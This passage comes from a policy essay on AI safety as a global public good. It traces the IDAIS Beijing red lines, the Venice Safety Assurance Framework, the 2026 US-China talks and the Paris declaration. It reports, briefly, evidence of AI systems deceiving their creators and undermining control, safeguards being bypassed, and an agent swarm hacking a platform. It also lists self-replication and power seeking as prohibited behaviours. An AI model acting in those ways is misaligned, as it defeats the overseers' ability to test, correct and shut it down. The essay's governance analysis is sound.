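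In the models, a large supply of safety knowledge doesn't guarantee a world at low risk, so the two are different goods. Gan reaches a similar result with a different model. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. In both models, the larger gain comes from restraint, which research funding alone can't bring about.

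### Whether a few powers could manage alone

Even if safety is undersupplied, fixing that may not require worldwide cooperation. Very few states host companies that can build the most advanced AI, and those states might supply safety by themselves, as what Olson called a privileged group.

The United States or China could quite plausibly pay for safety research, publish it, and benefit overall even if nobody else contributed. Either would find it harder to keep global risk low alone, because a state that restrains its own companies doesn't restrain anyone else's. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all of them. A government can impose such a rule at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that this is much harder beyond a sovereign state's borders, and that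 racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

The objection therefore weakens the claim that cooperation must be global more than the claim that cooperation is needed. Two or three governments might be enough as long as only two or three can build dangerous systems, but they would still have to agree among themselves.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one form such an agreement could take. The leader shares some of its technical discoveries, and in return the laggard stays out of the most dangerous line of development, much as states that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty received help with civilian nuclear power. Cash would work less well, because a leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge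 keeps the laggard strong enough to re-enter the race if the leader cheats. The bargain depends on the leader having something excludable to offer, which it would not have if it published everything. This is a reason to publish safety findings while withholding some capability research, though the safety-capability paradox makes the two hard to tell apart.

### Who pays, and on whose terms

Blomquist and colleagues also consider the political effects of calling AI safety a global public good. At present, people often hold the leading developers and their governments responsible for AI safety. The label may suggest that everyone is responsible, and shared duties are easy to neglect. Companies might also invest less in safety research if others expected them to give the results away.

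The theory of public goods describes who benefits from a good and leaves open who should pay for it. Everyone in a town benefits from clean air, but the factory may still have to buy the filter. The Venice text is fairly clear that the burden falls on developers, since it says that frontier developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines. The phrase "global public good" is more likely to suggest that the public should pay, because it reaches more people than the proposals do.

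The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Poorer countries had little part in creating the risk, and safety rules could slow their access to a technology they want for development. They raised the same objection to limits on emissions, and the UN climate convention includes the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in response. Some people reply that safe AI will eventually make every country richer. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that governments can set aside present inequality for the sake of promised wealth, especially if they have no say in the rules.

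The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its July 2026 dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to IT-Online, while most other groups put safety first. The Venice statement calls for every state to set up a safety authority but proposes no help for those that cannot afford one. If any of these states can host dangerous systems, they are a weak link, and richer countries would have a selfish reason to pay for safety there.

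## From the Beijing red lines to a shared task

The second IDAIS meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, six months before Venice. Its participants addressed the same dangers by drawing up prohibitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
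- Power seeking: taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- Assisting weapon development: substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: autonomously carrying out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: consistently misleading its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross any of the other lines.

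The red line on deception protects the other four, because a model that can hide its abilities from testers could cross any of them unnoticed. The lines are less sharp than the name suggests, since somebody has to decide what counts as "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". The signatories called for methods of testing the lines before any system came near them.

The Beijing statement cited the Cold War as a precedent, when coordination among scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The comparison suits a list of red lines fairly well, since arms control treaties are largely promises by states not to do certain things. It is weaker on enforcement, because private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments owned the warheads. Satellites also cannot detect a model's abilities the way they could count missile silos.

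On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. This is the organisers' account, and it records no commitment by the officials.

### What changed at Venice

The 2023 statement used the phrase "public good", but the Beijing text does not. A red line requires developers to refrain from something, whereas somebody has to supply a public good, so the Venice signatories had to think more about who pays, who checks and who responds when something goes wrong.

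| | Beijing | Venice |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers and government funders, with at least a third of their AI research and development budgets | Global funds supported by states, philanthropists, companies and experts |
| Who checks | Domestic regulators, with an international audit of each country's rules | Domestic authorities, independent auditors and perhaps eventually other states |
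| Who responds | Governments, which need "levers" to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating | Domestic authorities, following a global contingency plan |
| Penalty | Loss of access to global markets | Incentives and penalties, with market access as one example |

The Venice statement differs from the Beijing statement in emphasis and means. The Beijing signatories had already offered their red lines as "an international coordination mechanism" and called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers. The organisers clearly saw the Venice meeting as a sequel, since their press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, describes it as focused on enforcing the Beijing red lines.

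The Venice statement is milder on penalties than the Beijing text, which says access to global markets "should be conditioned" on a country's rules passing an international audit. The Venice statement only suggests this as a measure that states could adopt over time. Its main addition is emergency planning, since the Beijing text has no plan for what governments should do together after a system crosses a red line.

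### How Venice keeps the red lines

The Venice signatories used the name "Safety Assurance Framework" for the procedure that would stop developers from crossing the red lines. With cyberattacks, for example, experts would first agree on an early-warning threshold, a level of capability that suggests a model may be close to the line. The threshold might be the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in test software without human help. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing.

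The developer of a model above the threshold would have to submit a safety case. For a sufficiently advanced system, the safety case should also describe the company's incentives and lines of accountability. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims. A state could also forbid further training or deployment until independent experts approved the safety case, because a dangerous system could do harm even before release.

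Checks would continue after release, because AI systems may interact with users and with one another in ways that no one predicted in testing. IDAIS suggests continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on where critical systems rely on AI. Run-time checks could also confirm that the assumptions of the safety case still hold. For instance, if a developer had argued that a model was safe because it could not reach the open internet, the check would shut the model down once it got a connection.

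States would try to make their national frameworks comparable and recognise one another's. They would also need ways to verify safety claims, and the signatories list independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories also say that "globally trusted verification methods" have allowed states to reach agreements despite geopolitical tension. The Beijing text used the Cold War to show that rivals can coordinate, and this passage points to verification as the way they managed it.

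### The red lines after Venice

The fourth IDAIS meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, combined the two approaches. Its participants called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted developers to give safety assurances and design systems to be safe from the start. Their main concern was evidence that some AI systems could already deceive their creators and undermine control, which made the fifth Beijing red line the most urgent. IDAIS's summary of the Shanghai statement does not use the phrase "global public good".

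The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026. No public report of it seems to have appeared by December 2026, so no later IDAIS statement shows whether the group still uses the phrase.

AI systems have meanwhile moved closer to the red lines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that AI systems surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Whether either case crosses a Beijing line depends on what counts as "substantially" or "serious". The Singapore Consensus still lists "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" as a research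 priority, more than two years after the Beijing statement.

### Which research rivals can share

The Venice signatories asked states to treat AI safety as a field for cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". The request follows directly from a passage on foundational research. The signatories seem to have meant mainly that scientists in rival countries should be able to work together while their governments compete.

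RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) states Washington's difficulty in its title. The answer depends on the type of research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of technical safety work against four risks, including that joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. Testing whether a model can help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is a difficult case because it can involve national security secrets. Verification methods and shared protocols look more suitable for joint work.

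This result helps the Venice proposals, since verification is one of the two things their research funds would pay for. It also shows that states can separate only parts of AI safety from their rivalry. The red line on weapons depends on the tests that are risky to share. Each state would probably have to run them in private, and the others would need a way to confirm the results without seeing the details. The Venice signatories wanted such methods, but states cannot yet rely on them.

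The Singapore document is more optimistic. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They say that research on managing AI's risks is often "an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and that sharing much of it has "little to no competitive cost". The list of names is good evidence that scientists from rival countries can agree on what to study, but weaker evidence that their employers will share the results, because the exception for intellectual property could cover much of what leading companies know.

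All four IDAIS conveners sit on the steering committee. The document urges leaders to share information and collaborate on research "for the global public good". The phrase seems to mean the general welfare of humanity here, which is looser than its meaning in economics.

Reducing a shared danger can burden one side more than the other. Bengio and colleagues call misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download, a shared international concern because nobody can recall a model after its release. But ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes worldwide adoption of cheap open models as China's strategy, while most leading American models are closed. Strict limits on open release would therefore hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

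### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes making progress without a bargain, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel" and describes as modest but vital. Each country would test its models and adopt safeguards for its own reasons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that neither side would make these steps depend on the other doing the same or offering a concession. The two governments would still exchange testing protocols and ways to reduce risks.

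The approach avoids a serious weakness of safety by agreement, since a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs could end an agreement and its safety measures. It also suits countries that do not trust each other. A column in Jewish World Review argues that such countries can achieve "mutual visibility" even where trust is unrealistic. It quotes Sheehan's warning that leaders who cannot see the other side's safety work "will understandably assume the worst".

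However, parallel action leaves much of the public-good problem unsolved, because a government acting for its own reasons will neglect measures that mostly benefit others. Visibility helps more if AI safety resembles a weakest-link good. Parallel action is therefore a plausible first step, but restraint that requires large sacrifices, such as slowing development, would probably still need an agreement.

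### The US-China talks of 2026

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that the US and Chinese governments had held only one official dialogue on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new one in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the new dialogue existed and that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi agreed on the system at the White House later that month.

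In November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent also reported an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but Xinhua's account does not mention one.

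The alert system resembles a small part of the Venice emergency proposal, but neither Bessent's remarks nor the Xinhua account connects the two. The system covers two countries, and the US Treasury leads for the American side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

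Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the system does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement of "shared vulnerabilities". Agreed contacts and emergency procedures could prevent a miscalculation early in a crisis. But earlier hotlines have a poor record. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

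The talks went ahead despite serious disputes between the two governments. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, and China called the accusation "groundless". On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

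So far they have done so where cooperation requires them to give up little, as with an alert channel, which does not slow anyone's research. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The separation breaks down over restraint, which would reduce a country's lead, or at least its leaders may think so.

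### Safety talks as a tool of rivalry

Some people value the talks for how they could benefit one side. Former American officials argue in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. On the Chinese side, Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026) accuses leading American companies of using AI risk to keep competitors out, and "certain forces in Washington" of using it as a pretext for chip controls.

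Chinese officials have some grounds for suspicion. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and said this would require cooperation with China. He also urged the United States to slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News. The Beijing signatories had used the Cold War as an example of successful cooperation, so the comparison can work against them. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he called an American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

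The Venice proposals could raise the same suspicion. Conditional market access and mechanisms built into chips would enforce safety rules with tools governments already use against rivals. As long as American companies design the most advanced chips, China could reasonably fear that a monitoring mechanism would give Washington information or control. That is a good reason for several countries to develop and stress-test verification methods together, as the signatories insist.

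The talks can be useful even if the motives are selfish, because a government that attends to study its rival can still pass on a warning that prevents a disaster. The greater danger is that each side expects the other to be spying and reveals very little. Global Times also argues that AI risks are "inherently shared by all humanity" and that cooperation is an imperative, which is close to the premise of the Venice statement. The two governments seem to disagree more about whose progress should slow down than about whether the danger is shared.

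### The Paris declaration

A different group of countries went further, at least in writing. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration in Paris together with nine companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists neither the United States nor China among the signatories. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but no Chinese company did.

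The Paris signatories call the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and conclude that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. This is nearly the Venice argument, though they do not use the phrase "public good". They name several earlier initiatives as groundwork, but not IDAIS, so the similarity is not evidence that the Venice statement influenced the declaration.

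Several commitments match parts of the Safety Assurance Framework. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and a public repository of non-sensitive results. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies commit to share warnings of serious incidents.

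The declaration sets no capability thresholds or penalties. The signatories have not agreed to create a formal mechanism for sharing incident reports, only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". American companies have made promises, but their government has not joined them, and Chinese developers are not part of the arrangement. If one careless developer can endanger everyone, the nine states can improve their own safety practices but cannot make the world low-risk by themselves.
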